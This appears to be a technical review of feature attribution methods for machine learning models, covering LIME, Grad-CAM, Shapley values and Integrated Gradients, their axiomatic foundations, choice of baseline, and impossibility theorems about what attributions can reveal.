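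summed over its pixels, where $\bar x_u$ is the replacement value. An evenly coloured patch gets zero because replacing it changes nothing. This holds even if the model relies on that colour, so people who suspect that a model uses a clear sky or a plain background should choose a different replacement colour.

Garreau and Mardaoui also used the formula to predict that, if a model is smooth enough, LIME's scores should resemble Integrated Gradients scores summed over each superpixel. They compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per model, dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either.

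| Model | Layers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like network, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, large photographs | 88 | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3, large photographs | 159 | 0.35 |

Chance would give about 0.05 for the large photographs, so the prediction holds to some extent in every case. But for the deepest network, the two methods usually agree on only two or three of the five superpixels. The prediction would fail completely for a random forest, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, because Integrated Gradients would return zeros while LIME could still return nonzero values.

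A similar analysis for text, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), derived LIME's scores for a simple attention-based classifier and found that they closely matched the software's output.

### Grad-CAM can highlight what the network cannot use

Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, it can assign importance to positions that don't affect the classifier's output. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 at both the top and the bottom of an image, and the classifier multiplies the top value by 4 and the bottom value by 0. The gradient is 4 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so the average is 2, and Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 2.

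*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) proves that Grad-CAM can give positive scores to parts of an image that barely affect the output. The proof uses a network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. The weights are random, except that those connected to the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the lower half of the image has almost no influence on the output. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half.

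The theorem shows that the expected Grad-CAM score in the unused region is positive. Before the final ReLU, the score at any position is as likely to be negative as positive, because the random weights are symmetric around zero. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which makes the average positive. Grad-CAM therefore does not reliably leave the unused region blank, though the theorem doesn't imply that every map will highlight it.

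The experiment is more convincing because it uses a trained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image could not affect the output, and trained it on ImageNet. It classified 66.5 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for a version without the restriction. They made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part, half by pasting photographs together and half with an image generator.

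They measured the size of the map in the invisible part as a percentage of the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores. An even map would score 49 per cent. Grad-CAM scored about 22 per cent, and six related methods scored between 18 and 56. These highlights are wrong because changing those pixels cannot change the output, and this conclusion requires no assumption about unnatural images.

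Only HiResCAM, which multiplies each position by its own gradient instead of by an average gradient, scored zero. But it left the bottom 61 per cent of the image blank, when only 24 per cent was invisible to the network. So a blank area in its map doesn't prove that the network ignores that area.

The result may matter less for ResNets. They average each feature map before the final layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and replacing it with its average changes nothing. VGG networks treat positions separately, which makes the failure possible.

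### Broad theories and exact ones

Local function approximation is one of several broad accounts. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) covers more methods, including LRP-ε, by describing how each one divides up the terms of a Taylor expansion. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show that any attribution that is linear in the model, and changes little when the model's outputs change little, is a weighted integral of those outputs. This excludes the plain gradient, because a tiny, rapid wave in the output can change it greatly. The theory of Zheng and colleagues covers guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, which Han and colleagues leave out. Because each unification covers a different set of methods, a method's inclusion in one is little evidence of whether it is sound.

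Broad theories also tend to make weak predictions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a linear method differs from a gradient-times-input term by a limited amount if it satisfies completeness, ignores unused features, and changes only slightly when the model changes slightly. But the limit grows with the number of features and the curvature of the model, so for a large image network it may allow almost any difference. The bounds of Agarwal and colleagues imply that C-LIME may need more copies when the noise is very small, but in their experiments it needed fewer. The experiments don't contradict the bounds, which only guarantee that a certain number of copies is enough, but they show that the bounds are a poor guide to how many to use.

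The exact analyses predict specific results that an experiment can easily contradict, such as the kernel width at which a feature disappears. They also give users reasons to try several kernel widths in LIME and to avoid using Grad-CAM to locate evidence in networks that treat positions separately. But their proofs cover much less. Garreau and von Luxburg began with linear models, which need no explanation method, because they reasoned that a method that works poorly on them is unlikely to do better on a complicated model.

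The framework of Han and colleagues is most useful before anyone runs a method, because users must first decide which changes to the input they care about. It cannot guarantee that the software then measures the effect of those changes. For example, the framework describes LIME without the bins that the software uses, and the vanishing coefficient that Garreau and von Luxburg found for a linear model occurs only with those bins.

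## Do axioms single out one correct attribution?

Someone who has decided which changes to the input matter still has to pick a formula. The axiomatic strategy is to list the properties, or axioms, that every good attribution should have, and then prove that only one method satisfies them all. Anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept the method. The strategy comes from economics, where people use it to divide a project's cost among its participants.

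These are the usual axioms for a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. |
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature the model never uses gets zero (the dummy axiom). |
| Linearity | The scores for $af + bg$ are $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $g$. |
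| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |

### Shapley values

Shapley values are the only way to divide a payoff that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and a version of symmetry. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) bases the proof on simple games, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the payoff, so they get nothing under the dummy axiom. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares under symmetry, and completeness requires the shares to sum to 1. All other games are weighted sums of these games, so linearity determines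 how their payoffs are divided.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, replaced some of these axioms with consistency. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every set of features in one model as it does in another, its score in the first model must be at least as high. Symmetry was supposed to follow, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that it doesn't.

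For example, suppose $f = x_1x_2$, both features are 1 and the baseline is 0. If we always change $x_1$ from 0 to 1 before $x_2$, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. This rule is complete and consistent, but it treats two identical features differently. Van Batenburg (2025) proved a corrected theorem with symmetry as a separate axiom in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. The correction doesn't affect SHAP's formula, since Shapley values are already symmetric.

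### Repairing the proof for Integrated Gradients

The original argument for Integrated Gradients relied on two claims about path methods that turned out to be false as stated. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry.

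The claim about path methods relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more and that nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, pointed out that the theorem does not apply to networks, because a network's output can fall when a feature increases. Without the requirement that no share be negative, strange paths become possible.

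For example, take $f = x_1x_2$ again and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first goes right, up, left and down around the unit square, then right and up to the input. The product rises by 1 on each upward stretch, falls by 1 on the leftward one, and stays at 0 on the others. So $x_2$ gets a score of 2 and $x_1$ gets −1, even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the product on this square. This method still satisfies all four axioms.

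Lundstrom and colleagues ruled out such paths with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the weighted averages of path methods in which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline. There are infinitely many of these, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Shapley values average over all the paths that change one feature at a time.

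The claim about symmetry failed because the axiom only applies when two features have equal values in the input and in the baseline. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) explains that a path can be straight in those cases and bend in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, fixed this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when, for instance, a temperature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input, and symmetry forces it to be straight.

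This theorem still excludes Shapley values only by assuming a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues chose one path partly because it takes less computation. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300. That is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

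### Dividing up the volume of a box

The two methods can disagree about a simple function. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ be the volume of a box with a square base, where $x_1$ is the side of the base and $x_2$ is the height. Both variables are 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

If either feature is missing, the volume is 0. Whichever arrives last therefore gets all the credit, and the Shapley values are ½ each. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ along the line $x_1 = x_2 = t$:

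$$\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In both answers, the shares sum to 1, and both methods satisfy every axiom in the table. One argument for ⅔ is that the side of the base sets two of the box's three dimensions. In general, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally among the variables. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split naive in this case.

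But suppose the data record the area of the base, $A$, instead of its side. The volume is now $A x_2$, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. The box and the prediction are the same, so the answer of ⅔ depended on recording the side rather than the area. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because squaring a number is not a change of units. The Shapley values are ½ each in both versions, since they only use outputs with each feature fully present or fully absent.

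#### The axiom that decides

Sundararajan and Najmi identify, for each method, an axiom that favours it. Proportionality, which favours Integrated Gradients, applies to models that depend only on the sum of the features. It requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ is 216 at (5, 1), so the scores must be 180 and 36. Shapley values give 170 and 46.

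We can work out what this implies for the box. Let $s$ be the share of $x_1^2x_2$ that goes to $x_1$, and $r$ its share of $x_1x_2^2$. By affine scale invariance and linearity, these shares are the same for boxes of any size. If we expand the cube and add up what $x_1$ gets from each term, proportionality requires

$$x_1^3 + 3s\,x_1^2x_2 + 3r\,x_1x_2^2 = x_1(x_1+x_2)^2 = x_1^3 + 2x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_2^2.$$

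This holds for all values only if $s = ⅔$ and $r = ⅓$. Anyone who accepts proportionality must therefore accept ⅔ for the side of the box.

**Demand monotonicity** requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's score. Shapley values with missing features set to the baseline satisfy this axiom, but Integrated Gradients does not. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature, so at (1, 3), $x_1$ gets a score of 1. Raising $x_1$ to 4 raises the output from 1 to 3 but lowers the score of $x_1$ to 0, while its Shapley value rises from ½ to 1½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, admitted that preferring either method's answer for this function seems "somewhat subjective".

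Both axioms sound reasonable, but no method can satisfy both along with the rest, because proportionality leaves only Integrated Gradients. (Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in this proof too, and closed it with non-decreasing positivity.) The choice has to depend on the application. Proportionality makes sense for investors whose dollars are interchangeable, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems less natural for a model's features. Another of their theorems takes the rule about exponents as an axiom, which amounts to assuming the answer of ⅔. They conclude that a single best method is unlikely to exist.

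### Compared with what?

None of these axioms determines the baseline. If the baseline is a box with the same base but no height, both methods give all the credit to the height. In this example, changing the baseline therefore moves more credit than switching between the methods does.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. With a baseline of zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero would get a score of zero for it, although that level would be fatal. The same problem affects images. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale. The article compares several alternatives, each with its own drawback:

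| Baseline | Reason to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A single colour | Simple | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| The most different image possible | Every pixel differs from its baseline value | Contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | Removes detail, much as people imagine missing information | Favours fine detail over even areas |
| Random noise | Treats pixel values as unknown | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
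| An average over many random images | Reduces chance matches | Someone must choose the distribution |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero, but they warn that this is not enough. Someone could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If they used it as the baseline, traces of those changes could appear in the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image or noise for object recognition.

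The freedom to choose a baseline can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can influence.

Shapley values involve the same choice, because the uniqueness theorem assumes a known output for every set of features and doesn't determine how to fill in the features missing from a set. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that filling them in with average values gives a person of average height and weight zero attribution for both, even if the model relies on them. Once someone has chosen how to fill in missing features, the theorem still rules out every other division, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far in saying that the number of options makes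 the uniqueness result meaningless.

### How much three axioms already determine

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue, conversely, that the common axioms are too restrictive. Their argument uses only completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. If a model depends on a single feature, every other feature scores zero by the dummy axiom, so by completeness that feature's score is the whole change in output. A linear model is a sum of such models plus a constant, so by linearity each feature's score must be its weight times its difference from the baseline.

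Any smooth model is approximately linear near a point $x_0$. If $R$ is the error of this approximation, linearity gives

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R),$$

where $\phi$ is the attribution and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With $x_0 = x$ and a baseline of zero, the first term is gradient times input. To limit the second term, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also assume that changing the model's outputs by at most $\delta$ changes the attribution by at most $L\delta$. If all features lie between 0 and 1, then

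$$\lVert \phi(x, R) \rVert \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives). They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as a resemblance to edge detection, may therefore affect every method that meets these conditions.

The bound is loose even for the box. Gradient times input gives (2, 1), while the Shapley values are (½, ½). The distance between the two is about 1.6, but the bound allows about 6.5, even though the volume changes by only 1. For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose applying the theorem to smoothed copies. But the curvature at a ReLU's corner grows without limit as the smoothed copy approaches the original, so the bound becomes useless.

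The bound also does not cover Integrated Gradients. Adding a tiny, rapid wave like the earlier one, $0.001\sin(10{,}000(x_1 - x_2))$, to a model with two features changes its Integrated Gradients scores at (1, 1) by 10 and −10 when the baseline is zero, because the wave has slope 10 in $x_1$ and −10 in $x_2$ along the line $x_1 = x_2$. No modest value of $L$ can allow for this, and faster waves change the scores even more. The equation above still holds for Integrated Gradients, but the theorem does not guarantee that its second term is small.

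Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that small changes to the axioms can lead to contradictions. If we drop the baseline and require the scores to sum to $f(x)$, the scores for a model that always outputs 5 must sum to 5, but each score must be 0 because the model uses no features. Requiring interchangeable features to get equal scores even when their values differ also causes a contradiction. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (3, 1), this stronger form of symmetry would require scores of 2 and 2, but the other axioms require 3 and 1.

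#### Building attributions from rectangles

Their alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition. It starts from indicator functions, models that output 1 inside some rectangle and 0 outside it. For two features between 0 and 1 and the rectangle $a < x_1 \le b$, $c < x_2 \le d$, they propose these scores:

- $x_1$ gets $d - c$ if it lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise.
- $x_2$ gets $b - a$ if it lies between $c$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise.

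The reasoning is that if the range for $x_2$ is wide, most values of $x_2$ fall inside it anyway, so the condition on $x_1$ matters more. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model as closely as we like. Adding up the scores of the pieces gives

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(z, x_2)\,dz.$$

Each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly over its range. For the box, this gives a third attribution, (½, ⅓).

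The construction avoids the contradictions, but it gives up properties that many users would expect. The scores for the box sum to ⅚ instead of 1. For the model $f = x_1$, the unused feature $x_2$ gets a score of ½ at every input. Users could learn to ignore a score that never changes, but someone looking at a single prediction couldn't tell that $x_2$ is irrelevant.

The starting scores are also a choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call theirs natural, but others lead to different methods, including ones that average over real data instead of evenly spread values. The starting scores fix the weights in the integral of the model's outputs, and the framework doesn't determine which weights to use.

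### What the axioms are good for

Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. In their taxonomy, every method depends on at least one of five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference for comparison
- the path from the reference to the input
- the altered inputs that count as nearby
- the rule for passing relevance back through a network

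This is hard to dispute, since a formula has to specify something. Some choices can still be better than others, and Sarpong and Commey themselves defend axioms as a way to compare them. A proof that a method is complete holds for every dataset, whereas a good result on one benchmark might not carry over to another. Axioms also give people who disagree about which map is right a question they can settle for a given use. Two people who disagree about the box, for example, can discuss whether proportionality suits their problem.

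Axioms can also expose faults that are hard to see in a picture. Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, applies Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of three features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. If the network multiplies the first two features before the third, the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies the last two first, they are ½, ¼ and ¼. The function is the same, so the difference comes only from the order of multiplication. Sundararajan and colleagues reject DeepLIFT and LRP because they too violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores. But this requirement is only appropriate for questions about inputs and outputs. Someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer needs a method that can give different scores to two such networks.

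The axioms only sometimes identified the methods that later failed tests. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation violates sensitivity, a year before it failed the randomisation test. But the plain gradient also violates sensitivity, and it passed that test. Integrated Gradients satisfies every axiom in the table, yet the object stayed visible in its maps after the weights were randomised. A method that is complete and linear can still mislead people about what the model would do if a feature changed.

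## When does an attribution say nothing about how a model behaves?

Two models can receive the same attribution even though a small change in the input moves their outputs in opposite directions. Let $f(z) = z$ and $h(z) = 4z - 3z^2$, where $z$ is the only feature, and explain both at $z = 1$ with a baseline of 0. Each model outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this difference, so Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete method give the feature a score of 1 in both models. The slope at $z = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $h$. If $z$ is the dose of a drug and the output is the predicted benefit, a slightly higher dose would increase the predicted benefit under $f$ and reduce it under $h$.

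A score of zero can be just as misleading. At $z = 4/3$, $h$ is 0 again, so the feature's score is 0, even though the slope there is −4.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs of models exist for almost any question about how a model responds to changes near an input. They had in mind real uses, such as a study in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the rules for who may join a cancer trial. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

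### A user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. In the drug example, the null hypothesis could be that a higher dose raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers the output. The user sees the attribution $\Phi$ and applies some rule $T$, which turns it into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

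$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - T(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} T(\Phi(f)).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those for which the alternative is true, and inf means the smallest value over the set. Specificity is therefore the lowest probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting a false one. For any rule that ignores the attribution, sensitivity and specificity sum to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives ½ for both, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. A useful rule must have a sum above 1.

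The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, the class must include models that do the same there and continue in straight pieces outside it.

The first assumption usually holds for images, where the baseline is often black. It doesn't strictly hold for the cancer trials, because an eligibility rule either applies or doesn't. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption if the behaviour inside the neighbourhood is also piecewise linear.

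Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every rule $T$ satisfy

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1.$$

No rule can guarantee better results than guessing. "Linear" has a fairly weak meaning here: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, a feature's score may depend only on its own function.

The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. Suppose we want the first model to fall with slope −2 between $z = 0.8$ and $z = 1.2$, equal 1 at $z = 1$, and have an attribution of $\varphi$ there with a baseline of 0. By completeness, its output at 0 must be $1 - \varphi$. The model's behaviour in the neighbourhood doesn't determine its output at 0, so we can set that output to $1 - \varphi$ and connect it to the neighbourhood with a straight line. We can build a second model in the same way, with the same attribution,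 that rises between 0.8 and 1.2. The rule receives the same attribution for both models, so it rejects with the same probability $t$. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - t$ and its sensitivity at most $t$. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the constructed model can be a sum of such one-feature functions.

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows only that an explanation must fit badly in some neighbourhood, which may be far away. Here the explanation fails in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

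### How often does the worst case happen?

One bad pair of models is enough to prove the theorem, because specificity and sensitivity depend on the worst model in each set. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the proof yields infinitely many such pairs, but these pairs could still be rare among the models people train.

They therefore also averaged over a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope at $x = 1$. According to their proposition, the signs disagree for 25 to 50 per cent of the models if the average of $X^n$ over the baseline distribution is between ½ and 1. If $n = 2$ and that average is 0.75, the signs disagree for about 31 per cent.

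However, the proof also assumes that the baseline values themselves average zero, which the proposition does not state. With a single baseline point at 0.8 and $n = 2$, the proposition's condition holds, but the signs disagree for only about 2 per cent of the models. Even in this small family, how often the signs disagree depends heavily on the baseline.

#### Eight datasets

The experiments covered five tables of data (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

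- Recourse: is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does in 80 per cent of comparable cases? Someone might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not all. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the gradient to be a good guide.

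Part of the failure on the tables probably comes from how the recourse test uses the scores. The test treats a positive score as a reason to raise the feature. In the linear model $3z$ with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives a score of −3 at $z = -1$ because the feature is below its baseline, even though raising $z$ raises the output. The tables were centred, so zero was the mean of each feature, and many values must have been below it. This would explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline. SHAP has the same problem because it compares the input with the training data.

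A user could correct for this by dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline. That might have improved the results, but the theorem would still apply, because it already covers rules that use the input and the baseline. Many people interpret the scores without this correction, as in the test, so the results are relevant to practice.

The sign problem doesn't explain the results on images, where zero is already the lowest pixel value. Even the gradient failed there, which is odd because changing one pixel by a tenth of its range is a small change, and the gradient should usually predict whether the output rises or falls. Rounding errors may have contributed, because the output sometimes didn't change at all when Bilodeau and colleagues tried very small changes.

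### Querying the model directly

A user who wants to know what the model does when a feature changes can simply change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a basic version of this, which tries $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ in each of $p$ features and reports a response if the output rises in any of them. A model that never responds never causes a false alarm, so specificity is 1. Suppose the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, and changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any feature. They give the sensitivity as

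$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query for one feature detects the response with probability 0.4, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. For ten features changed together, the probability per query is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001, so a sensitivity of 90 per cent takes about 22,000 queries.

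These figures are too optimistic for the worst case. The formula assumes that the response extends equally far on both sides of its peak, but the peak may lie at the end of the range. Half of the response for each feature is then outside the range, and the probability per query falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A 90 per cent chance then requires 11 queries for one feature and about 22 million for ten.

For a single feature, direct querying can therefore take less computation than Integrated Gradients, and it answers the user's question. The number of queries depends on $L$, which users rarely know. With $L = 100$, one feature takes about 1,150 queries in the worst case. For many features together, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no querying strategy avoids exponential growth in the number of queries unless the user knows more about the model.

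### What an explanation rules out

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that we can always tell from the gradient whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. But in their proof, they choose the size of the change after fixing the model. If we fix the size first, a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beside it, so its gradient there is zero, just like a constant model's. So how much we can learn from the gradient depends on which models are possible.

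Günther, Szabados and colleagues, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, build a theory on this dependence. They start with the set of functions the user considers possible. The prediction at $x_0$ rules out every function with a different output there. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. An explanation that rules out no further functions is trivial. For example, an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but trivial.

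Ruling out a few functions is not enough if the rest can still do anything. Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible the remaining set $\mathcal{G}$ is by its Rademacher complexity. Pick $n$ random inputs $x_i$, flip a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average quality of the match is

$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

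If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a value of 1 means that the set can match any labels, so knowing that a function is in the set gives us no information about its outputs at those inputs. A set with a single function has a value of 0, because one fixed function matches coin flips only by chance. An explanation is informative if it makes the value lower than it is when we know only the prediction.

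Straight lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1 have a complexity of ½ on one random input $x$ between −1 and 1. The best line has slope 1 or −1, depending on the label, so the complexity is the average of $|x|$. Knowing the gradient at the origin leaves only one possible line, which reduces the complexity to 0.

If we now allow every differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after the gradient is known. The random inputs almost certainly miss $x_0$, so we can draw a circle around $x_0$ small enough to exclude them all. A function can then have the required gradient inside the circle and match any labels outside it.

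A limit on the slope doesn't help, because the function can still turn quickly. Nor is it enough for every function to stay very close to a straight line, since tiny, steep ripples can produce any gradient at $x_0$. What helps is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|g(x_0 + t) - g(x_0) - g'(x_0)\,t\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2.$$

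The gradient then correctly predicts the direction of the change for any distance less than $2|g'(x_0)|/\beta$. For the function $h$ from the drug example, the slope at $z = 1$ is −2 and $\beta$ is 6, so the distance is ⅔. Lowering the dose from $z = 1$ raises the output at first, but the output returns to its original value of 1 exactly at $z = ⅓$.

#### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation, including anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age under 60", together with its precision, which is, among inputs that meet the rule, the share that get the same decision. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision.

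| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
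| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

Some of the positive results for trees of limited depth require enough random inputs.

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because Shapley values depend on the model's behaviour far from $x_0$. However, they use only the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. Random inputs almost never share one if the features are continuous. A deep tree can therefore give each random input any label within its own tiny box and change the output in some other box to restore the average, leaving the SHAP values unchanged.

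The same holds for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. For such a model, SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature's own function differs from its average. So an attribution can be perfectly accurate without being informative in this sense.

An anchor without exceptions and a nearest counterfactual both describe an entire region. If the nearest input with a different decision is 3 units away, every input closer than that gets the same decision. In practice, though, algorithms search for some nearby input with a different decision, which gives no such guarantee. For all differentiable functions with limited slope, a gradient also becomes informative when combined with a guarantee that it changes slowly within a certain radius of $x_0$.

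#### What counts as information

An explanation is "not informative" in this sense if it places no useful limit on the model's outputs at a given set of other inputs. Such an explanation can still tell us something useful. Suppose an anchor gives a rule, and 99 per cent of the applicants who meet it get a loan. An applicant picked at random from that group has a 99 per cent chance of approval. The anchor still counts as uninformative for deep trees, because Rademacher complexity lets us choose the tree after seeing the random applicants and place the exceptions exactly where those applicants are. Shapley values also reveal the model's average output, which by completeness is the prediction minus the sum of the scores.

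An explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces complexity at all, however slightly. For example, the gradient reveals a function completely when $\beta = 0$ and reveals less and less as $\beta$ grows, but it counts as informative for every finite $\beta$. Günther and colleagues say that the next step is to measure the amount of information.

### Advice that has to jump

People who seek recourse after a decision goes against them want advice that works, and they expect similar people to get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models these demands cannot both be met.

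An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that the user can make and that improves the output enough. Its length doesn't matter, and any successful direction will do. If no change would succeed, the attribution can be anything. An attribution method is robust if its attributions change continuously with the input. For almost any way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

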